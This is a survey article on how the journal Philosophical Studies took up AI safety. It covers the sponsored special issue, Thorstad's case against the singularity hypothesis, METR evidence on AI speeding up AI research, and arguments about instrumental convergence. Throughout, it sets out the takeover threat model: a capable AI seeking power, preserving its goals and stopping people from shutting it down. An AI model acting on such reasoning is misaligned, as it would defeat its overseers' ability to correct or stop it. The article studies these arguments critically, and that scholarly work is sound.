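# Philosophical Studies and the philosophy of AI safety

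## The journal, its AI collections and the argument they examine

*Philosophical Studies* is a journal of analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, which works by explicit argument and often uses tools from logic and probability theory. Herbert Feigl and Wilfrid Sellars founded the journal in 1950. The Dutch publisher D. Reidel took over publication in 1972, and Reidel's corporate successor, Springer, now publishes twelve issues a year. Since 2023 the journal has regularly published work on artificial intelligence (AI), including arguments about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The largest group of these papers appeared in July 2025 as the AI safety issue (volume 182, issue 7).

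### The journal's standing and its special issues

Wayne Davis and Jennifer Lackey are the editors-in-chief of *Philosophical Studies*, which publishes only analytic work and welcomes papers that apply formal techniques to philosophical problems. On the journal's website, Springer reports a median of 24 days from submission to first decision, about 647,500 downloads in 2024, and an impact factor of 1.1 for 2023, which means that recent articles drew about one citation each that year on average. Philosophers ranked the journal among the ten best in informal polls in 2012 and 2013. *Has philosophy become more 'Scientific'?* (Rehren and Armbruster 2025) studies 9,954 articles from three "high-profile generalist philosophy journals", *Philosophical Studies*, *Noûs* and *Synthese*. A generalist journal takes papers from every branch of philosophy, so most of its readers do not work on AI.

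Most papers reach such a journal individually, through open submission. Guest editors, usually academics from outside the journal's staff, organize special issues, also called collections. They choose a theme, write a call for papers and often invite particular authors. Philosophical Studies' call for *Generative AI Companions*, with a deadline of June 2026, is typical. Its three guest editors set out the questions, name three invited contributors and welcome papers of up to 10,000 words from anyone else. Every paper then goes through the journal's ordinary double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not know each other's identities.

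Guest editors control the subject and much of the pool of authors, but they cannot publish whatever they like. A special issue is good evidence that its papers met the journal's standard, but weaker evidence that philosophers in general care about the subject, because a few organisers chose it.

### The argument for AI catastrophe

Much of the journal's AI safety issue concerns a single argument. Its best-known proponents are Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They have stated it in several ways, but the usual version has four steps.

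1. Rapid growth to superintelligence. Once machines can do AI research as well as people can, they will improve their own designs. Each improved system will be better at making the next improvement, and machine intelligence will quickly exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. This is the singularity hypothesis.
2. Orthogonality. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A system does not become kind by becoming clever.
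3. Instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. They would want to survive, to keep their present goals, to improve their abilities and to gather resources. A superintelligence would therefore tend to seek power, at humanity's expense if necessary.
4. Failure to shut the system down. A machine that people have switched off can do little for its goals, so a capable machine has a reason to stop them. If it is much more intelligent than they are, it will succeed.

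If all four steps hold, the first superintelligence with badly chosen goals will probably destroy humanity or take lasting control of its future, and the people who built the system will not get a second attempt.

Orthogonality by itself is only a claim about what is possible, and someone could accept it while expecting nearly every real AI system to be harmless. Instrumental convergence turns the possibility into a prediction, because it implies that a sufficiently capable agent is dangerous even if its goal is trivial. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but they contain atoms it could use and they might switch it off. Sharadin writes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that if nothing in principle restricts the goals of arbitrarily intelligent agents, then, on Bostrom's reasoning, "potentially scary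 things follow". Rapid growth explains why the machine would be strong enough to prevail and why engineers would have no time to learn from smaller failures. The claim about shutdown rules out the obvious remedy of switching the machine off.

An objection to one step does not always defeat the whole argument. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, for instance, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a sudden explosion of intelligence, so rejecting rapid growth does not rule out systems that become dangerous over decades. Rejecting instrumental convergence weakens the argument more, because without it there is little reason to expect a machine with arbitrary goals to seek power.

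The argument appeared in parts between 1965 and 2014. The statistician I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, analysed rapid growth in machine intelligence in "The Singularity", published in 2010 in the specialist *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Bostrom named and defended orthogonality and instrumental convergence in "The Superintelligent Will", published in 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, also a specialist journal. He assembled the whole case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

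Much of the discussion stayed outside academic publishing. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the field's ideas spread through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, shed academia's baggage "and, perhaps, some of its strengths". One of those strengths is anonymous review by people with no stake in the conclusion, which a journal like *Philosophical Studies* could add.

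### How two collections came about

Seth Lazar, Claire Benn and Pamela Robinson of the Australian National University and Todd Karhu of King's College London edited the journal's first AI collection, *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence*. Normative theory is the study of what people ought to do, value or believe, and the editors wanted to know how thinking about AI might improve it, in ethics, in the theory of action and in the theory of knowledge. The collection treated AI as a topic for moral philosophers, with no particular emphasis on catastrophe. The editors invited all the papers, which went through the journal's standard double-blind review. One of them, Linda Eggert's "Autonomised harming", came out in July 2023. Lazar (2024) announced the collection in March 2024, in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies*. It had eight papers then and later grew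 to ten.

The AI safety issue, by contrast, grew out of a programme at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks founded to do safety research and build the field. According to its *About Us* page, the Center recruits philosophers because the concepts of AI safety "are still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and philosophers are good at clarifying concepts. The page credits Bostrom, Chalmers and the ethicist Peter Railton with already having helped develop the field.

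In 2023 the center hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. Guest speakers included Railton, Shelly Kagan, Hilary Greaves and L. A. Paul, along with technical researchers from DeepMind, Berkeley and Cambridge. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to cover the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at a machine-learning conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the award to February of that year.

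Besides producing papers, the fellowship aimed at "promoting and incentivizing" such research across academic philosophy, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, which lists the special issue in *Philosophical Studies* among the results. The call for papers went out on 20 June 2023, with a deadline of 1 November. It named as editors Hendrycks and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark and one of the fellows. By the end of the year, the fellows had written 21 papers and the special issue had received more than 30 submissions (Center for AI Safety, 2023).

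### What the AI safety issue contains

The finished issue has 22 papers on pages 1495 to 2078, according to the contents list in the Digitale Bibliotheek of the Dutch national library. Several papers have more than one author, and only the first is named below.

Only David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" is chiefly about rapid growth. Four papers are about what capable machines would want or do. Adam Bales considers whether advanced AI would conform to expected utility theory, on which a rational agent picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest total value, with each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. J. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin examine instrumental convergence, and Maarten Boudry asks how useful natural selection is as a guide to AI development. Elliott Thornley, Simon Goldstein and Sven Neth write about shutting AI down.

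The largest group, with six papers, deals with alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals or behaviour match what people want or what is right. Iason Gabriel, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Harry Lloyd ask whose wishes or claims should count and how to combine them. William D'Alessandro considers machines that follow moral rules, Raphaël Millière looks at conflicts between the norms that developers train into language models, and Ariela Tubert connects misalignment with existentialist ideas about choosing one's values.

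Another five papers are about the nature of the risk or the boundaries of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) opens the issue by asking whether AI safety is simply any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden from gradual catastrophe, Herman Cappelen argues that safety measures could make matters worse, Frank Hong explains why AI should not replace humanity, and Robert Long asks whether protecting people from AI conflicts with treating AI systems well. The last three papers concern problems that can arise without superintelligence. Christian Tarsney writes about deception and manipulation, Benjamin Levinstein about detecting lies in language models, and Rachel Etta Rudolph about bias.

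Eight of the issue's 22 papers are mainly about one step of the standard argument. The other 14 either start from a different account of the danger or discuss what should be done about it.

### How independent the issue is

Seven of the 22 first authors, almost a third, are named in the fellowship's news about its own output: Harding, Goldstein, Gallow, Thornley, D'Alessandro, Sharadin and Long. The number of papers by fellows could be higher, since there were about a dozen fellows and some may be co-authors. Kirk-Giannini was a named editor and also co-wrote the opening paper, and the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists the special issue among the products of his fellowship.

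So one organisation recruited the philosophers, paid for their time and planned the volume, and its founder was one of the two editors named in the call. This tie between sponsor and journal is closer than readers of *Philosophical Studies* would ordinarily assume. Conferences and research grants produce special issues in every field, and nobody dismisses the papers for that reason, but this sponsor had a declared interest in getting academic philosophers to take the subject seriously.

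Peer review is some protection, but a weaker one than it sounds. If all 22 papers came from the thirty-odd submissions of 2023, the journal accepted between half and three quarters of them, a high rate for a journal of its rank. The review also could not always have been blind in practice. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* gathers drafts that the fellows posted online under their own names to get comments. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) was one of these drafts, and the finished paper appeared in the issue as "Instrumental divergence". A referee who knew the field would have recognised it. Another worry is that referees may not know the field. In Daily Nous' *The Demand for "AI & Philosophy" Hires & Expertise*, a reader told the philosophy news site's editor that a friend with no experience of AI was getting requests from top journals to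 review papers about it.

The papers' conclusions are better evidence of whether the issue was meant as advocacy. An advocacy issue would probably not include Thorstad's argument that the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis lack support, or Cappelen's that safety work may backfire. Some of the doubters were also fellows, including Gallow, who used the center's funding to question a claim on which its concern partly rests. The two camps share other sources of funding too. Thorstad has thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a frequent supporter of work on existential risk, for financing a sceptical paper on power-seeking. The sponsors seem to have influenced which questions philosophers worked on far more than which answers they gave. That influence is still considerable, because a dozen philosophers with seven months to spare might otherwise have written about surveillance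 or unemployment.

### Uptake since 2023

An early count in the Scopus database found no citations of Cappelen's paper, *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (2025), but the count came soon after publication, and philosophy papers gather citations slowly. Editors' plans are more informative so far. John-Stewart Gordon and David Gunkel are editing another collection in *Philosophical Studies*, on the ethics, metaphysics and epistemology of machines that could exceed human intelligence. Gordon extended its deadline to the end of October 2025 (*Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, 2025).

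One of the papers accepted for it is *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, in which Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that a rational agent need not preserve its own goals. This directly challenges part of instrumental convergence and shows that the debate has continued since the AI safety issue. The group of people involved is still fairly small, however. The paper came out of a project of the Future Impact Group and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Southan, Ward and Semler belonged to a reading group that Adam Bales led. The 2026 companions call draws on different people, but it covers the relationships that users form with chatbots, not existential risk.

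Other generalist journals have also turned to AI. *Philosophy Compass*, which specialises in surveys for non-specialists, published D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide to the parts of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most. *Synthese* set a June 2026 deadline for papers for its collection *The Philosophy of Generative AI* and planned another collection on knowledge and agency in the age of AI. Neither collection takes catastrophe as its theme.

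There is also a new specialist journal, *Philosophy of AI*, which Vincent Müller and Guido Löhr founded because existing journals covered either more than AI or more than philosophy. Löhr's (2025) *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* introduces the first volume, which opens with existential risk. In the lead article, Cappelen, Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the argument for catastrophe to the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the ways either premise could be false. The first premise corresponds roughly to rapid growth, though it doesn't specify a pace, and the second combines everything about goals, power and shutdown. The article was followed by four commentaries and a reply, a format that editors reserve for subjects on which they expect real disagreement.

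Hiring has changed even faster than publishing. In *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, Charles Lassiter searched the main English-language listings and found that the share of philosophy posts mentioning AI rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025. He puts the uncertainty in any one year at 10 to 15 per cent of the count, which is far too small to affect the trend. The editor of Daily Nous, who commissioned the analysis, suspects that much of the activity is "catch-up" with established applied fields such as bioethics. The figures cover every kind of work on AI, from algorithmic fairness to machine consciousness. They reflect demand for people who can teach and write about AI, but don't measure how many of those people think about extinction.

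### Critics of the growth

Some philosophers regard all this as a mistake. The most pointed critic is Alice Crary of the New School for Social Research. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she traces the concern with existential risk to transhumanism, the movement to transcend the human condition through technology. In the 1990s Bostrom belonged to a transhumanist email list and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. By 2014, she writes, he had "converted disreputable Silicon Valley transhumanism into mainstream analytic philosophy". If she is right, the decisive step came a decade before the journal's AI safety issue, which consolidated a change that had already taken place.

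Crary's main charge is that money gives "immensely damaging ideas a foothold with philosophers and the public", in the words of Public Seminar's summary of her inaugural lecture, *Philosophy in the Time of Techno-Fascism*. Her examples are research institutes whose donors include technology billionaires, but the AI safety issue also fits the pattern well, since without the grant there would probably have been no fellowship, and without the fellowship no special issue in that form. Crary also holds that AI safety, as its advocates understand it, leaves out the harms that AI does now, such as biased algorithms and fake news. This charge fits the issue less well, because the issue includes papers on bias and on deception by existing systems, and Kasirzadeh's paper is about how smaller harms could build up into a catastrophe.

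Crary has made this case in an established journal. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Philosophy* published her lecture, which describes longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, as "ideological cover for the harms of AI". Organised criticism is also appearing elsewhere. In 2026 the University of Copenhagen's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety*, funded by the Carlsberg Foundation, invited papers that map and criticise research on AI safety and existential risk.

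In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2026), Dan Kaufman objects mainly to philosophers who use chatbots in their research, and only in passing to those who worry about obligations to machines. But his view of philosophy would also count against much of the journal's AI safety issue. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science and will never produce a "pile of truths". The fellowship rested on the opposite hope, that philosophers could clarify a young field's concepts well enough for engineers and officials to use the results.

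## Thorstad on whether machine intelligence would explode

The usual argument for AI catastrophe begins with the singularity hypothesis, a step that David Thorstad thinks critics have paid too little attention to. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis requires extremely fast and long-lasting growth in machine intelligence, and that its defenders have not given enough evidence to expect either the speed or the duration.

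Thorstad's wording became more cautious between drafts. In the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis until better evidence arrived. The published article uses "undersupported" and "low credence" instead. The newer wording fits better, because most of the argument shows that the hypothesis lacks support, not that it is false. But he still writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial".

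### What the hypothesis claims

Thorstad's definition has three parts: a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity comes when humanity's fate depends on machines far more intelligent than any person. Some advocates set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times human level. David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

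Many earlier critics doubted that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, or that machines would reach the human level at all. Thorstad grants both for the sake of argument and disputes only that machine intelligence would then grow explosively. The impressive abilities of current AI systems therefore do not refute him by themselves.

The type of growth determines how demanding the hypothesis is. A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage each year. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years; if the quantity doubles every two years, it takes 20. Most advocates have in mind faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite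 at 18.

The growth must also last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would be infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that fast early growth, even if hyperbolic, is weak evidence about what happens several orders of magnitude later.

### Five reasons to expect slower growth

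Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so it is not enough for proponents to show that explosive growth is possible or that a few considerations favour it.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research productivity also fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued through that period only because companies put vastly more labour and money into research. Thorstad argues that employing machines as researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in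 the problem itself, whoever works on it.

This is good evidence that AI research will also get harder. But a better AI system, unlike a new drug, can itself do research in the field that produced it. Harder problems may therefore not stop an explosion if research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Some parts of AI development, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, look hard to speed up.

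The fourth reason is physical limits. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Limits like these mean that growth must eventually stop, but it could stop just above the human level or far beyond it.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes these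 metrics to supply one that shows consistent exponential growth, and writes that "so far, no plausible metrics have been provided."

However, whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, and the same problem arises in the dispute over Bostrom's argument.

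### Chalmers and the Turing example

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers develops I. J. Good's idea that each generation of machines will design a more intelligent one. His argument that this process would continue relies on the proportionality thesis, on which increases in a designer's intelligence always bring proportionate increases in its ability to design intelligent systems. He supports the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that their design abilities differed only slightly, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

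Thorstad objects that the example is a single point at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also argues that the example relies on conflating intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work, and it is not obvious that the machines he designed had any design ability.

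Both objections succeed against the example. The second has less force against the thesis now that AI systems do a good deal of AI research, because researchers can measure how much a more capable system adds to it. The first applies to these measurements too, because they cover only a short stretch of the curve.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's argument is more precise. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by recalcitrance, the effort that one more unit of intelligence costs:

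rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

If the machine does the research itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence *I*, then how *I* grows depends on recalcitrance (*k* and *c* are constants).

| Recalcitrance | Rate of change of *I* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*c*) | (*k*/*c*) × *I* | Exponential growth |
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/*I*) | *k* × *I*² | Infinity in finite time |
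| Rises with intelligence (*c* × *I*) | *k*/*c* | Linear growth |

In the first case, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which is exponential growth and could be quite slow. In the second, it improves four times as fast, because it applies twice the effort to a problem half as difficult. In the third, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out. The 7.5-month doubling comes from Bostrom's fuller model. In this simplified model, a system that reached infinity at 18 months would first double after nine months.

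So Bostrom needs recalcitrance to fall, and he offers several reasons to expect it. Engineers might emulate a human brain and then quickly simplify it, give a system far more knowledge, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad agrees that these could plausibly improve a system but sees no reason to think they would together cause an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold and start improving itself rapidly. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

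The remaining evidence is historical. Bostrom supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months while the effort applied to them stays roughly constant, which he says roughly matches Moore's law and advances in software. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the case that leads to infinity. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since each doubling of hardware eventually required eighteen times as much research, and that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did.

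The first answer is weaker than it looks, because Thorstad's figure is the effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors by about three million. The last doubling took eighteen times as much effort as the first but added about one and a half million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell about 80,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen steeply enough for Bostrom's equation to give an explosion.

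Thorstad's case therefore depends on his second answer. If every doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then each unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort to add in 2014 as in 1971. That means recalcitrance rose, and growth would be slower than exponential. Whether the history favours Thorstad depends on how one measures intelligence.

### METR's time horizons

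The best candidate for the metric Thorstad asked for comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they then fit a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from a task's length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

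From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to the test, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend meets Thorstad's challenge as he stated it, because performance on useful work has grown exponentially for years and the rate has risen.

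The trend seems fairly solid. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. The horizons are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

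Results from everyday work are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times Google's. Models also remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

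Even a perfect measure of task length would not be a measure of intelligence. Suppose a long task is a chain of small steps and one mistake ruins it. Halving the error rate per step then roughly doubles the length of task a system can finish (its horizon), so a modest gain in reliability looks like a huge gain in horizon. A system with a thousand times another's horizon need not have anything like the godlike powers that a system a thousand times as intelligent would have under the singularity hypothesis.

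Companies also spent more on computing power throughout the period, so the trend does not show that AI would keep improving at this rate on its own. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, would by then make up a sizable share of spending on computing and could no longer expand so fast.

### Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply

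Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who co-edited the journal's AI safety issue, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replied directly to Thorstad and other sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They posted the paper on the PhilPapers archive and said they hoped to publish it in a journal. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still cited the PhilPapers version.

They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which keeps the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks, from a weak version, which needs only a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the similar position that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that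 matter for safety in a short time.

This is a good reply, though it concedes a lot. Most of Thorstad's reasons concern growth over many orders of magnitude, and he allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold speed-up that later stalls would be consistent with his argument and could still overwhelm the people who have to make the systems safe. But it would not be the singularity that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom described.

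Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, with a model of when explosive growth would occur. Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous, meaning that research drives progress but ideas get harder to find. In a basic version, hardware is fixed and *A* is the quality of AI software. The growth rate of *A* is research effort divided by *A*^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort is proportional to *A*^γ, because better software lets the same computers do more research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(γ−β). If γ is larger than β, progress speeds up as software improves, and if γ is smaller, progress slows down even with machines doing all the work.

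In this model, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson set γ at 1 by default, so doubling the effective computing power doubles the research effort. Growth then accelerates if *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles, is above 1. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not settle whether growth accelerates, and Thorstad would need to show that *r* is below 1 for AI research.

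Both numbers are open to dispute. One reader of the draft objected that a thousand copies of a system share the same blind spots and are less useful than a thousand different researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a brilliant engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people. Another reader pointed out errors in the draft's estimates of *r*, and Kirk-Giannini acknowledged them. The corrected 90 per cent interval for one of the estimates runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which spans the threshold.

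### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides the most direct evidence so far. METR's staff studied internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

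Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times as much labour. Progress comes from computing power and better software, so software must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas then run out faster too, which brings the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve in informal reports.

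These numbers give some support to both sides. AI has sped up its own development, as the singularity hypothesis predicts, but Cotra estimates that ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, which is the kind of diminishing return Thorstad described.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the evidence into three links: how much research labour a more capable model provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is limited, and how much further progress the effort brings. He finds the first link much stronger than he had thought and the third a little stronger. This is a better test of Chalmers's proportionality thesis than the Turing example, because it compares real gains in capability with real gains in research.

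The second link concerns Thorstad's bottlenecks. Progress doubled even though computing power did not start growing any faster. Davidson takes this to rule out the strongest bottleneck view, on which extra labour makes little difference without extra computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. A twofold gain is also well below the tenfold ceiling in Thorstad's example. Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible and thinks an explosion "could go either way".

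Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect that in 2027 there will be an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their forecast extends recent trends, which Thorstad warns against, but only by a year or so. His warning has more force against predictions that growth will continue through several more orders of magnitude.

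### What follows for existential risk

On Bostrom's account, rapid growth in machine intelligence lets a single project pull so far ahead that its system can dominate the world. Thorstad thinks the argument for existential catastrophe loses much of its support without this growth. The obvious objection is that catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and Joseph Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume one. Thorstad welcomes such arguments but thinks they face three extra difficulties.

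Slower growth gives rival projects time to catch up and humanity time to learn and respond, so it is less clear that one system could take control. Less powerful systems may also be unable to destroy humanity. Carlsmith's argument relies on ordinary abilities such as hacking, persuasion and access to weapons, and Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is distant, safety research done now may be useless for the systems that eventually matter, and later generations will be richer and better informed.

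The last difficulty is now much weaker. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if progress never accelerates on its own, and the systems that will do that research closely resemble ones that people can study today. The first difficulty is weaker than it was in 2024, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could gain a lead without an intelligence explosion. The second is as strong as when Thorstad wrote, because building capable systems sooner does not explain how they would overpower everyone else.

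## Whether capable AI would seek power and resist shutdown

Rapid growth would make a machine powerful, but whether it used that power against people would depend on its goals. The usual argument for catastrophe relies on Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In 2012 he wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, stable goals, self-improvement, better technology and resources, and later writers such as Carlsmith add power.

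### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis combines a claim about what would be useful with a claim about what agents would do. An argument for catastrophe also needs a third claim, about how far they would go:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
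3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The second claim is harder to establish than the first because it depends on everything else the agent wants, and the third is harder still. Most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

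A machine with a single goal, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker, would have no such scruples. But the second claim could still fail, because pursuing something useful can mean giving up something else. J. Dmitri Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him, but he won't try to make it because he values the time more. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face much lower costs. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about the machine's desires. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent needs less time and fails less often, whatever it wants.

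### Gallow's model of random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the second claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible world a score for how well it would satisfy her desires. He draws the scores at random, assuming that every world has the same expected score, that a score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that each world's score is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If she favours some kinds of act more than chance would predict, those acts are convergent in a weak sense.

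If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. If she has three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome gets the full score of that outcome, good or bad, while an act with many possible outcomes gets an average, which is usually closer to the middle. This makes the certain act more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances that Sia prefers each of the three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

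The model also favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes. If she keeps her desires, she will pick whichever prize she now prefers, but with new desires she might pick the other one. If all the scores come from the same distribution, then in two cases out of three she does better by keeping her desires.

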